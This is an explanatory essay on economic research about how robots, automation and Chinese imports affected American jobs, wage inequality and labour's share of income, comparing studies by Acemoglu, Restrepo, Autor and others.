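Suppose ten furniture makers each employ 100 people and sell 100 sofas a week. One buys robots, so it needs only 80 people for every 100 sofas, and it cuts its price. Its sales rise to 150 sofas and its staff to 120. The lower price leads customers to buy 2% more sofas overall, so the industry sells 1,020. The other nine firms sell the remaining 870 and need only 870 people. Economists call this shift of sales from rivals to the adopter "business stealing". The adopter employs 20% more people, but the industry as a whole employs ten fewer. A researcher who compared the adopter with its rivals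 would conclude that robots create jobs.

In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo studied about 55,000 French manufacturers, of which 598 bought robots between 2010 and 2015. Hours worked at those 598 firms rose by 10.9% relative to other firms. But a 20-percentage-point rise in an industry's robot adoption was associated with a 3.2% fall in its employment, because competitors shrank by more than adopters grew.

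In a 2020 paper that also used French data, Philippe Aghion and three colleagues found instead that automation raised employment in plants, firms and whole industries, even for unskilled factory workers. They counted other machinery as well as robots, which may explain part of the difference. The increase across whole industries held only where French firms faced foreign competition. In the example, if the nine rivals are abroad, the adopter's country gains 20 jobs and other countries lose 30. Both French studies are therefore consistent with business stealing, but they differ on how much of the business was taken from other French firms. An earlier paper by three of Aghion's team had used Acemoglu and Restrepo's method on French localities and found that robots reduced employment.

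A fall in one industry's employment does not necessarily reduce national employment, because its former workers may find jobs elsewhere. Comparisons between whole localities capture some of that movement, so they are more useful here than studies of firms or single industries.

### Is the American result an outlier?

In *American workers need lots and lots of robots* (2022), the economics blogger Noah Smith contrasted six studies with Acemoglu and Restrepo's and wrote that essentially everyone else links robots to higher employment. Four of the six follow organisations that adopted the technology: Canadian companies, Spanish manufacturers, Japanese nursing homes and Finnish firms that received a technology subsidy. Because these four track adopters, they cannot show whether robots raised or lowered employment overall.

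The other two studies are better evidence for Smith's case. Katja Mann and Lukas Püttmann used patents to measure automation in American industries and found that it raised local employment, mainly through service jobs, but patents cover much more than robots. Daisuke Adachi, Daiji Kawaguchi and Yukiko Saito studied Japan over four decades and found that falling robot prices increased employment. Smith describes this as a study of companies, but it compares industries and regions, so Japanese firms taking business from one another cannot easily explain the result.

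*Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) provides a fuller test by pooling 644 employment estimates from 33 studies. On average, it finds almost no relationship between robots and employment or wages. The results are worse for workers in some cases, including the United States, manufacturing and middle-skilled jobs. Smith is therefore right that the American result is unusual internationally, but it is not unusual among studies of the United States.

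That agreement among American studies is weaker support than it looks, because many of them use the same robot data and similar methods. In their 2024 version, Guarascio and colleagues warn that economists tend to replicate influential papers, and cite *Robots and Jobs* as an example. *Robots and wages* (2025), which pools 2,468 wage estimates from 55 papers, also finds an average effect on wages close to zero. It finds little sign of selective publication in general, but some evidence that authors who focus on the United States tend to favour negative results.

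Guarascio and colleagues combine these different studies by converting each estimate into a correlation, which measures how closely robots and employment move together rather than how many jobs are lost per robot. They also mix studies of firms with studies of regions and countries. Their near-zero average correlations are evidence against mass unemployment caused by robots, but they cannot be compared directly with a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot.

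In 2026 Smith also accused Acemoglu of inconsistency. In a new paper, Acemoglu, Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott find that wages grew faster in American commuting zones with lower birth rates, and attribute this to labour-saving technology developed in response to a shortage of young workers. Smith asks how automation can raise wages there if *Robots and Jobs* found that robots lowered them. A possible answer from the task model is that wages are higher where workers are scarce, so a machine that replaces them has a larger productivity effect. But as Smith notes, if robots are a special case, the 1990–2007 result is a weaker guide to the effects of other kinds of automation.

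## How much of the rise in wage inequality does automation explain?

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation explains about half of the change since 1980 in relative pay between groups of American workers defined by education, age, sex and background. The estimate covers software and specialised machinery as well as robots, which had only a modest effect on pay by themselves. Inequality also grew among graduates of the same age, sex and background, so the estimate does not mean that automation explains half of the total rise in inequality.

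### Measuring the tasks that workers lost

Nobody kept a record of which tasks machines took over, so Acemoglu and Restrepo had to infer how much work each group of workers lost. In their 2022 study, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, they divided American workers into 500 groups by sex, five levels of education, five age bands, five racial and ethnic categories, and whether they were born in the United States. For each group they estimated task displacement, the share of its tasks lost to automation between 1980 and 2016.

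The calculation starts from the labour share of each industry. In their *Supplement to “Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality”* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo show that, if nothing else changes, an industry's labour share falls roughly in proportion to the tasks that machines take from its workers. Two assumptions then divide the loss among groups. Machines took over only routine tasks, and within an industry every group lost its routine tasks at the same rate. Leaving aside some small adjustments,

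task displacement = sum over industries of (share of the group's pay earned in the industry) × (the group's reliance on routine jobs there ÷ the industry average) × (percentage fall in the industry's labour share due to automation)

Suppose a group earns half its pay in car factories and half in shops, and automation has cut the labour share by 20% in car-making (from 60% to 48%) and by 5% in retail. The group gets 60% of its car-factory pay from routine jobs, against 40% for all car workers, so its relative reliance on routine jobs there is 1.5. In shops its reliance is average, or 1. Its task displacement is therefore 0.5 × 1.5 × 20% plus 0.5 × 1 × 5%, or 17.5%. Managers in the same car factories would have a much lower figure because they do little routine work.

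To estimate the last term in the formula, Acemoglu and Restrepo have to separate automation from everything else that lowers an industry's labour share. They use the part of each industry's decline predicted by its adoption of robots and its spending on specialised software and dedicated machinery. Their *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025) updates the measure for 49 industries, and the three predictors account for half of the differences between industries in how far the labour share fell. The paper classes the third of occupations with the most routine content as routine. In this version, people with postgraduate degrees lost few of their tasks, while groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay range lost 15–20%.

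### Relative pay

Groups that lost more tasks did much worse. In the 2022 study, task displacement accounts for 50% to 70% of the changes in the wage structure, depending on how displacement is measured and what else the regression includes. In the 2025 update, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that ten more points of task displacement went with a 24% fall in a group's relative pay, or about 20% after controlling for sex, education and how its members' industries fared. (These are changes in logarithms, so the ordinary percentage falls are slightly smaller.) With those controls, displacement explains 53% of the variation, down from 66%. That share is still impressively high, since the regression now compares groups with the same schooling.

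Like the local comparisons in *Robots and Jobs*, these regressions measure only relative effects, so they miss any gain that all groups shared. They are evidence that automation widened the gaps between groups, but they cannot show whether it made anyone poorer.

Imports, weaker unions and wider markups (the margin of prices over costs) are rival explanations, because they affected many of the same industries. A wider markup also lowers the labour share directly, so its effect could be mistaken for automation's. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured each group's exposure to these changes in two ways, first by the industries it worked in and then by its routine jobs in those industries. The second is the tougher test because it allows for the possibility that Chinese competition, for instance, hit routine workers hardest. Accounting for this exposure, measured either way, barely changed the relationship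 between task displacement and pay. They estimated offshoring separately and found that it contributed less than automation.

### From relative pay to actual pay

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate changes in real wages by putting their measure into the full task model, which adds the productivity effect, shifts of spending between industries, and ripple effects. Ripple effects spread the losses across groups, which narrows the gaps between them. In the 2025 estimates, groups exposed to automation bear only about 40% of the initial shock, and other groups bear the rest.

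In the 2022 model, with all these effects included, automation accounts for 50% of the change in the wage structure and 80% of the rise in the college premium, the pay gap between college graduates and people with only a high-school education. Automation lowers real wages by 8.8% for men without a high-school degree and by 2.3% for women without one. Yet it raises total factor productivity (TFP) by only 3.4% over the whole period, less than 0.1% a year.

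These numbers are consistent because the productivity gain includes only the savings from automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that automating a task saves 30% of its cost. Firms spend the other 70% on machines instead of wages, so it is no gain to the economy. A TFP gain of 3.4% then implies that machines took over tasks worth about 11% of national output, since 30% of 11% is roughly 3.4%. Labour earns about two-thirds of output, so workers lost around a sixth of their tasks. The saving is enough to raise the average wage by about 5%, but people with little schooling had done a disproportionate share of the automated tasks, and they lost more from automation than they gained from the saving.

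The evidence for the wage levels is weaker than the evidence for the gaps. The 30% saving comes from studies of industrial robots in factories, and Acemoglu and Restrepo apply it to software in banks and shops because they have no figures for other technologies. If the true saving were 60%, the productivity gain would roughly double and fewer groups' wages would have fallen in absolute terms, but the regressions would look much the same.

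### Jobs that paid above the market rate

The 2022 model also assumes competitive labour markets, so it leaves out rents, the wage premiums that workers earn because of unions, licensing rules or employers who pay extra to keep staff motivated. These premiums can make automation profitable for a firm but wasteful for the economy. When a firm automates a job that pays a premium, the displaced worker loses the premium as well as the task.

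Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for such losses inside each of their 500 groups. The worst-paid members of a group presumably earn no premium, so automation should lower their pay only by reducing demand for the group's labour. Better-paid members should lose more, except at the very top, where machines can't do some of the jobs. The data fit this pattern. For every ten points of task displacement, wages fell by about 16% in the lower part of a group's pay range and by 25–30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles, while wages at the 99th percentile fell by about as much as those at the bottom. If automation had only reduced demand equally across the group, the losses would have been the same throughout.

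They also checked whether exposed groups had moved out of high-premium jobs. They identified these jobs in four ways: by pay differences between industries and occupations, by how much people's wages fell after they lost the job, and by two measures of how rarely people quit. All four suggest that automation pushed workers towards jobs with smaller premiums. Estimates of the premium in the automated jobs range from 19% to 45%, with a central figure of 35%.

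High pay can also compensate for dangerous or unpleasant work, and automating that work is a benefit. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjust for this using a 1977 survey of working conditions, but the conditions it measured explain only 9% of the pay differences. Either conditions mattered little or the survey measured them badly. The evidence on quitting is more persuasive, because people have no special reason to stay in a job whose extra pay only makes up for its drawbacks.

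Including the lost premiums changes the results for 1980–2016 considerably:

| Estimated effect of automation | Lost premiums left out | Lost premiums included |
|---|---|---|
| Real wage, men without a college degree | −2.4% | −8% |
| Real wage, women without a college degree | +2.4% | −2.2% |
| Average real wage | +4.5% | +0.5% |
| TFP | +3% | +0.3% |

The real wage of men without a college degree fell by 6.5%, slightly less than the model predicts. Total factor productivity (TFP) rose by about 30%, nearly all of it because of technologies other than automation. Automation adds less to TFP when displaced workers lose wage premiums, because they produce less in their new jobs and this offsets part of the cost saving on the automated tasks.

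The near-zero productivity gain is the most fragile of these results. With a premium of 20% instead of 35%, the loss offsets 60% of the savings rather than 90%. With a premium of 50%, automation lowers TFP by almost 0.5%. A saving of more than 30% per task would matter just as much, but it would make the productivity gain larger.

*Automation and Rent Dissipation*, due to appear in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, also revises the 2022 estimate. It attributes 52% of the rise in inequality between groups to automation, with 42 points coming from lower demand for the displaced groups' labour and ten from lost premiums. The earlier competitive model attributed 50% to lower demand alone. Acemoglu and Restrepo think it overstated that effect by counting some of the lost premiums as lower demand.

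This work makes it harder to treat automation and the decline of unions as rival explanations. Suppose a firm replaces a welder with a robot because the union wage makes the welder expensive. The welder's loss has two causes, and there is no obviously right way to divide it between them. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat wage premiums as fixed features of jobs, so they attribute the loss to automation. An economist who started from the welder's bargaining power could reasonably describe it as the loss of a union job.

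### Is "routine" the same as "automated"?

The measure is based on who did routine work in industries that bought automation equipment and had a falling labour share. It doesn't show whether a machine replaced a particular worker, so the estimate could include the effects of anything else that hurt these people. One possibility is domestic outsourcing, in which a company replaces its own clerks or cleaners with a contractor's cheaper staff. Acemoglu and Restrepo list outsourcing as a subject for further research.

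They reply to the general objection by showing that the result holds under many variations, including other definitions of routine work and other sets of controls. The pattern within groups also supports their case, because a rival cause would have to hurt exposed groups most in the upper middle of their pay range and least at the bottom and the very top. Weaker unions might fit that pattern, but a lower minimum wage would not, because it hurts the worst-paid most.

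The labour share is a less reliable basis for estimating automation's effect. The three automation measures account for only half of the differences between industries, and even that is a correlation across just 49 industries. Firms that buy a lot of software may also come to dominate their markets, which would lower the labour share for reasons other than automation. Controlling for markups and market concentration reduces this problem, but economists measure both imperfectly.

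The industry data also begin only in 1987, so Acemoglu and Restrepo scale the change up to cover 36 years. But men's pay worsened most in the 1980s, when factories were shedding jobs in a deep recession and inflation was eroding the minimum wage. They assume, reasonably, that automation proceeded before 1987 as it did afterwards, but this leaves the estimates least certain for the years that matter most. They also estimated shorter periods separately and found suggestive but inconclusive signs that the loss of premiums was larger early on, as one would expect if firms automated the most overpaid jobs first.

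### Is the middle really disappearing?

The best-known sign of automation is the decline of middle-paid work. In *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, Hunt and Nunn (2019) dispute that this happened in the United States when automation would predict. Most studies rank occupations by average pay and track how many people work in each. Hunt and Nunn instead sorted individual workers into fixed bands of real hourly pay, from 1973 to 2018. The middle bands shrank, but the top band grew markedly while the bottom one shrank slightly, so the overall shift out of the middle was towards higher pay.

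That average combines very different trends for women and men. Women moved up from 1982 onwards, while men moved down sharply in the 1980s, recovered a little between 1992 and 2003, and changed little after that.

Hunt and Nunn also found a fault in the usual evidence. The US Census Bureau redefined its occupations in 2000, and this made low-paid occupations appear to have been growing before then. Allowing for the break, their share of jobs trended upwards only from 2002 to 2012, long after computers arrived and inequality began to rise. Occupations are in any case a poor guide to inequality, because 86% of the increase in the variance of (log) wages since 1973 occurred among people in the same detailed occupation. Hunt and Nunn published a revised version in 2022 under the title *Has U.S. employment really polarized?*

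This is a serious problem for the claim that automation created a growing mass of low-paid jobs. It is less of a problem for the 2022 wage study, which compares the pay of demographic groups and does not depend on growth in low-paid work. Rising education may also hide part of the effect. Hunt and Nunn acknowledge that a growing share of people without a college education work in low-paid occupations, though fewer people now lack a college education. Changes in how American occupations are defined cannot explain why middle-paid work also shrank across western Europe.

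Hunt and Nunn argue that studies of occupations cannot settle whether, or how much, automation raised inequality. That is a good reason to prefer evidence on the pay of individuals or groups. But the 52% estimate covers only pay gaps between groups. If automation compresses pay within the groups it affects, as Acemoglu and Restrepo now find, it must contribute less to overall inequality than to those gaps.

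### Pay at the bottom since 2020

The wage study ends in 2016, and a few years later inequality fell. After the pandemic, wages grew fast among the lowest-paid. In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that this growth reversed roughly a third of the rise since 1980 in the gap between earners at the 90th and 10th percentiles. The college premium fell too. They attribute this partly to stronger competition for workers, as employers were short of staff and young people without degrees became much more willing to leave for better-paying firms.

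Automation had not been reversed, so the episode shows that pay at the bottom also depends on how easily workers can leave a bad employer. That supports economists who stress employers' power over wages. But restaurant and shop workers gained most, whereas automation mainly displaced people nearer the middle, and a staff shortage can raise a former machinist's pay without bringing back the old job. Employer power also fits into the newer model. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that an employer who must raise everyone's pay to attract one more worker will hire too few people and automate too much.

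The wage compression had ended by 2025. Vacancies had fallen well below their 2022 peak, and pay was growing more slowly for the lowest-paid quarter of workers than for the highest-paid, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's wage tracker.

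## How much did imports and offshoring contribute?

Chinese imports eliminated more American factory jobs after 2000 than industrial robots did, and did so faster. Estimates of their share of the total decline in those jobs range from a tenth to more than half, largely because economists count different things. Offshoring is harder to measure, because trade statistics seldom show whether an imported product replaced work the importer once did itself or work done by a rival. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that offshoring changed relative pay less than automation did.

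### Comparing towns that made different things

China opened up to foreign trade and investment from 1992 and joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Its share of the world's manufactured exports rose from 3% in 1991 to nearly 18% in 2015. Economists call this surge the China shock. Most had expected any harm to rich countries to be spread thinly. They thought a furniture worker in North Carolina who lost a job would move to another industry or city, so less-educated workers everywhere would each lose a little.

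Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, tested this by comparing commuting zones, an approach that Acemoglu and Restrepo later adapted to robots. The exposure calculation is the same, but it uses the growth of Chinese imports, now measured relative to the size of the American market, instead of added robots. If Chinese furniture imports grow by an amount equal to 20% of the American furniture market, and a tenth of a zone's workers make furniture, the zone's exposure rises by two percentage points.

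Imports can also rise for domestic reasons. A housing boom, for example, increases demand for both Chinese and American furniture, which would hide the harm from competition. The three economists therefore use Chinese sales to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Spain, to predict each industry's imports, much as the robot study used European adoption. This method would give misleading results if something else, such as a change in taste, affected the same industries in all these countries.

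Autor and colleagues also compared zones with equally large manufacturing sectors, so the results depend on what the factories made, not how many there were. Between 1990 and 2007, the zones more exposed to Chinese imports had higher unemployment, lower wages and more people outside the labour force. They conservatively attributed a quarter of the national fall in manufacturing employment to these imports.

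### Lost orders and lost spending

In *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016) traced job losses from Chinese imports beyond the factories that competed with them. They first estimated, using data on 392 manufacturing industries, that direct competition eliminated 560,000 jobs between 1999 and 2011, about a tenth of the 5.8 million that manufacturing lost.

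A furniture factory that closes also stops buying plywood, screws and glue. When Acemoglu and colleagues included suppliers and their suppliers, the loss rose to 985,000 jobs in manufacturing and 1.98 million in the whole economy. They could not tell what happened to industries that bought from the affected ones. Those industries could buy cheaper foreign parts, but some lost a specialised local supplier.

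Displaced workers may find jobs in growing industries, but they may also spend less, which eliminates other people's jobs. To estimate the net effect, Acemoglu and colleagues looked at local industries with no exposure to Chinese imports. These industries did not grow faster in the areas most exposed to Chinese imports, as they should have if displaced workers had easily found new jobs. Including this evidence gives an estimated loss of 2.4 million jobs, so the central range is 2.0 to 2.4 million.

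The lower figure omits reduced spending and new jobs elsewhere, while the higher one omits suppliers in other parts of the country. Neither adjusts for effects that the whole country shared, so the fair comparison is with the sum of local job losses to robots, 756,000, rather than the national estimate of 400,000. Chinese imports eliminated about three times as many jobs as robots on that basis, though the years differ slightly.

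### Places that did not recover

Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010, so the following decade is a good test of whether the damage was temporary. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found little recovery by 2019. They estimate that imports lowered the share of working-age Americans with a factory job by 1.54 percentage points, or 55% of the actual fall. The resulting fall in the overall employment rate was about 86% as large as the import-driven fall in factory employment, so other local work made up for only about one lost job in seven. The 86% is the midpoint of estimates from two data sources, 74% and 97%.

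Few people moved away. The working-age population clearly fell only among immigrants and among native-born adults aged 25 to 39. Falling house prices may have encouraged renters to stay and made it harder for owners to sell and leave. Government payments rose somewhat but replaced little of the lost income. Most of the increase came through Social Security and Medicare, which largely go to people who have retired or can no longer work.

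Education made a large difference. North Hickory and Raleigh-Cary, both in North Carolina, were among the most exposed 5% of zones. In North Hickory, 43% of working-age people had a factory job in 2000 and 16% had a degree, compared with 17% and 34% in Raleigh-Cary. In zones with few graduates, each extra point of Chinese imports lowered the factory employment rate by 1.7 points and the overall rate by 2.5, so employment outside factories fell too. In zones with many graduates, the overall employment rate eventually rose, though largely because people left.

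Coal-mining areas followed a similar course after 1980, when new production methods and changes in energy demand reduced the need for miners. Employment stayed low for more than 25 years, and the population barely responded for the first 20. Local economies can therefore also recover slowly from job losses that trade did not cause, although the coal decline affected far fewer places.

In a 2019 model of trade between American states, Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro estimate that Chinese imports eliminated 550,000 factory jobs between 2000 and 2007, which is close to the lower estimates from the comparisons of industries and places. They are more optimistic about recovery, estimating that workers had mostly moved to other work within 13 years, but the local evidence to 2019 contradicts this.

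| How economists estimated the effect of Chinese imports | Period | Share of the fall in factory employment |
|---|---|---|
| Direct competition only | 1999–2011 | 10% |
| Model of trade between states | 2000–2007 | 16% |
| Direct competition and lost orders | 1999–2011 | 17% |
| First comparison of places | 1990–2007 | about 25% |
| Later comparison of places | 2001–2019 | 55% (of the fall in the employment rate) |

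The 55% is best treated as an upper estimate because it attributes all the growth in imports to China's rise. The 2013 calculation counted only about half of that growth, the part that could be confidently traced to changes in China. Halving the 55% in the same way would bring it close to a quarter. The estimate also assumes that imports had no effect, good or bad, on a zone with no exposure.

### New jobs for other people

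In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) tracked individual workers between employers from 2000 to 2019. By 2019, one standard deviation more exposure to import competition had reduced a commuting zone's factory jobs by 1.4% of its original working-age population, or about one factory worker in seven. But it had increased other jobs by 3.5% of that population, mostly after 2010, so exposed places ended up with more jobs than they would otherwise have had.

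Former factory workers took few of the new jobs, which were mainly in health care, schools, shops and restaurants. Most went to people who had been under 18 in 2000 and to immigrants in their first American job. About 62% of the net gain was in jobs that paid in the bottom third of the national range, and 6% in the top third. Women and graduates gained most, while native-born black and white workers without degrees bore nearly all the net losses.

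The original factory workers' employment rate was about one percentage point lower than elsewhere in 2010 and had nearly caught up by 2019. But more of them worked in low-paying industries, and fewer had moved up into well-paid jobs. They were also less likely than similar workers elsewhere to have taken a job in another zone. Autor and colleagues conclude that these workers never fully recovered their lost earnings and grew older in the same places while the local economy changed.

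The 2021 study found no recovery in the same places. The 2025 study attributes this to the population growing faster than the number of jobs, which left the employment rate still about a percentage point lower in 2019 (an estimate that is not statistically significant). But the 2021 study found no clear change or a small decline in the working-age population, whereas the 2025 study found growth of 3% to 5%. The 2025 study controls for fewer initial differences between zones, so some of the population growth it attributes to Chinese competition may have had other causes. The size of the jobs recovery is uncertain for the same reason.

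### Tasks sent abroad

The China shock studies mix import competition with offshoring. A phone that Foxconn assembles in China for Apple and a chair from a Chinese company that competes with American furniture makers both count as Chinese imports. According to research that Autor and colleagues cite, plants that assembled goods for multinational companies produced 55% of China's manufactured exports between 1995 and 2005. Autor and colleagues cannot separate the two kinds of import in their own data.

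Studies of individual firms can help separate the effects of import competition and offshoring, but they reach different conclusions. Philippe Aghion and four co-authors found that French firms cut jobs when China exported goods like those they sold, but not when it exported goods like those they bought as inputs. This suggests that competition caused most of the job losses, although French suppliers may also lose work when their customers switch to Chinese parts. In the United States, Christoph Boehm, Aaron Flaaen and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar found that much of the decline in factory employment occurred at plants owned by American multinationals that were expanding abroad at the same time. Offshoring may therefore have mattered more in the United States than in France.

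In their 2022 wage study, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that losing a task to foreign workers reduced a group's relative pay about as much as losing one to a machine, as the task model predicts. But offshoring explains less of the overall change in pay than automation does. Their main measure of task displacement also includes some offshoring, so part of the 50% to 70% of the change that it explains comes from work sent abroad.

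Imports can matter more for factory employment than for the pay gaps that Acemoglu and Restrepo study. Chinese competition was intense in a few industries, such as furniture, clothing and electronics, and mostly came after 2000. The wage study starts in 1980 and compares groups whose members work in many industries. A shock that badly hurts furniture towns may barely change the average pay of a group such as men in their forties with a high-school diploma. Software that replaces routine work in factories, banks and shops affects many more of these men.

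### The gains from trade

Cheap imports also helped people, including some in the towns that lost factories. Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager estimate that consumer prices fell by about 1.4% for each percentage-point rise in import penetration from China. Autor and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, Chinese imports would have lowered prices by 1.25%. In 82 commuting zones, with 6% of the population, the average resident would still have lost more income than they saved, while the average resident elsewhere would have come out ahead. In standard trade models, the overall gain is only about 0.2%, which would mean that a third of Americans lived in zones that lost on average. Few economists regard these losses as an argument for tariffs. Hanson told Brookings that nothing in the paper "challenges the idea that free trade raises gross domestic product".

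Firms that buy Chinese parts may also expand. Zhi Wang and three co-authors (2018) estimate that, when the effect on these firms is included, trade with China raised local employment in the United States, mainly outside manufacturing. Acemoglu and colleagues had found no stable effect on such firms. The two studies measure imported inputs differently, and neither result is reliable enough to establish whether total employment rose or fell.

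In *US Exports and Employment* (2019), Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu find that growing American exports to the world created nearly as many jobs between 1991 and 2007 as Chinese imports eliminated. This is evidence against blaming trade in general for job losses, but it is a weaker defence of trade with China, because exports to Canada or Mexico might have grown without it. From 2000 to 2012, annual American imports of Chinese manufactured goods rose by $292 billion, while annual exports to China rose by only $71 billion.

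Germany sold much more to its new trading partners. Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and Jens Suedekum (2014) studied its trade with China and eastern Europe from 1988 to 2008. Regions that competed with imports lost jobs, but exporting regions gained more, for a net gain of about 442,000 jobs. Almost all of the net gain came from trade with eastern Europe, which bought many German goods as it opened to trade. Trade with low-wage countries therefore need not reduce a rich country's factory employment if those countries buy enough of its goods.

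Nicholas Bloom, Kyle Handley, André Kurmann and Philip Luck think American workers adjusted better than the China shock studies suggest. In *The China Shock Revisited* (2024), they find that service jobs replaced factory jobs in areas exposed to Chinese imports, mostly within the same firms. About 40% of the factory losses came from sites that stayed open but switched from manufacturing to activities such as research, management or wholesaling. Areas with many graduates, including much of the West Coast, gained many service jobs, while much of the Midwest and South gained few.

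Autor and colleagues (2021) confirm this regional divide but find no average gain in service employment. Some "lost" factory jobs did not involve a closure, because the sites switched away from manufacturing. But blue-collar workers gain little from this, since a machinist cannot easily stay on when a factory becomes a design office.

### Productivity and weak demand

Some economists think trade was secondary. Michael Hicks and Srikant Devaraj of Ball State University calculated in 2015 that productivity growth accounted for almost 88% of the factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2010. They estimated how many workers manufacturers would have needed to make their 2010 output at 2000 productivity levels, and attributed the difference between that number and actual 2010 employment to productivity growth.

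This calculation can attribute job losses to technology when imports caused them. Suppose that an industry has two plants with 100 workers each. One makes 100 chairs a day and the other makes 50. Chinese competition closes the second plant, so output per worker in the industry rises from 0.75 chairs a day to one. At the old average, making the remaining 100 chairs would have taken 133 workers, so the calculation attributes 33 of the 100 lost jobs to higher productivity, even though neither plant installed new machines.

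In 2018, Susan Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, found that most of the apparent growth in American manufacturing output came from computers and electronics, because statisticians count a faster chip as more output. Output in the rest of manufacturing grew slowly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a thriving industry was cutting jobs because machines could do the work.

Robert Lawrence and Lawrence Edwards make a better case for the productivity explanation in *US Employment Deindustrialization* (2013). They argue that factories became more efficient over many decades while demand for goods grew too slowly to keep the same share of people employed in making them. This explains why manufacturing's share of American jobs was falling by the 1950s, and why it also fell in countries with large trade surpluses. But such a long trend does not explain the collapse after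 2000. The recession after the 2008 financial crisis accounts for some of the later losses, and estimates that run to 2011 may wrongly attribute some of those losses to trade.

### Can trade and automation be separated?

Trade and automation also influence each other. Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen found that European firms facing more Chinese competition invested more in information technology and filed more patents. Cheaper computing and communications also made it easier to manage a supplier in Shenzhen. If a carmaker buys robots because foreign rivals have cut their prices, both trade and automation cause the resulting job losses, and any split between them is partly arbitrary.

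Import competition and automation mostly hit different places, which makes their effects easier to separate. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found almost no correlation between a commuting zone's exposure to Chinese imports and its share of routine jobs, and they used this to estimate both effects in *Untangling Trade and Technology* (2015). Import competition reduced total employment and hurt all the main occupational groups, including managers, as one would expect when a whole plant closes. Places with many routine jobs lost production and clerical jobs, but gains in other jobs offset most of those losses, so total employment changed little, although women's employment fell.

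That result fits Acemoglu's account of pay better than a simple story in which machines leave people without work, since workers who move from routine jobs to worse-paid ones remain employed. Routine work is also only a rough proxy for automation. When Acemoglu and Restrepo measured industrial robots directly, they did find job losses, even after accounting for Chinese imports.

The timing suggests that trade was the main reason for the sudden drop after 2000. Autor and colleagues point out that technology did not obviously speed up in 2001, and that productivity growth slowed after 2004. They also reject the argument that machines would have eliminated the same jobs anyway, because it doesn't account for how quickly the jobs were lost and how few places bore the losses. If the decline had been slower, more of it could have happened through retirement, and fewer people in the same town would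 have been looking for work at once.

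## Did income move from labour to capital, and was automation the cause?

In the United States, income did move from labour to capital, mostly after 2000, but the size of the shift depends on what counts as labour income. In most large European economies, labour's share of income fell less, fell earlier or did not fall at all. Automation probably explains much of the fall in the American industries that automated most, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the national fall.

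### The American figures

The official US labour share is at its lowest since the series began in 1947. *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) put it at 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, which the Bureau later revised to 52.8%. The series covers businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of GDP. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) compares the latest figure with 63.9% in early 2000, but the 2000 figure comes from an older version of the data.

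The US Commerce Department's figures are lower because they count only employees' pay and benefits, as a share of all domestic income. By that measure, workers received 49.6% in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which they receive less than half.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that the labour share of national income stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until 2001, and that it had fallen especially steeply in the preceding year (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). But the pay of the least educated men fell most in the 1980s, when the national labour share had barely moved. Income therefore shifted among workers first, and the shift from workers to owners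 came mainly later.

The latest drop in the labour share is weak evidence of automation. The labour share is labour costs per unit of output divided by the price of that output. In the year to the second quarter, businesses' prices rose by 4.7% and their hourly pay by only 3.6%, while productivity grew at about its long-run rate. Pay often lags behind a burst of inflation and may catch up. It probably hadn't by the third quarter, when labour costs per unit fell at an annual rate of 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Unless prices fell even faster, the labour share dropped again.

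### What counts as labour income?

A self-employed plumber's income comes from her work, her van and her tools, and statisticians have to divide it between labour and capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour for their work as employees in the same sector. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found that this method increasingly understated what the self-employed earned from their work, which produced about a third of the published fall in labour's share of US income up to that time.

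Business owners can also take their pay as profit. Many American doctors, lawyers and other owner-managers have done so since the 1980s, because tax changes made it attractive. Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick estimate that this relabelling accounts for about a third of the fall in the labour share of American corporations since 1978.

Pay in company shares causes a similar problem, because official pay figures miss some of it. Andrea Eisfeldt, Antonio Falato and Mindy Xiaolan found that counting it in full reduces the measured fall in manufacturing's labour share by about a third. Most of this pay goes to managers and highly skilled staff, so counting it raises labour's overall share but adds little to the measured income of machinists or clerks.

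How statisticians treat intellectual property makes the largest difference to the measured labour share. Suppose a drug company sells $100 million of medicines, buys no materials, and pays $60 million in wages, including $10 million to its researchers. Statisticians used to treat research as a running cost, which gave a labour share of 60%. They now treat it as investment, which adds $10 million of new knowledge to the company's output. Output is then $110 million, wages are still $60 million, and the labour share is 54.5%. The more companies spend on research and software, the more this change lowers the measured share.

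In 2020, Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng calculated that the new accounting treatment of intellectual property explains the entire long-run fall in the US labour share in the national accounts. They are right that the accounting matters, but the old method was flawed too. A company that earns more from patents and software and spends less on workers pays out a smaller share of its income as wages. If the software replaced clerks, Koh and colleagues are attributing to intellectual property the same fall that Acemoglu attributes to automation.

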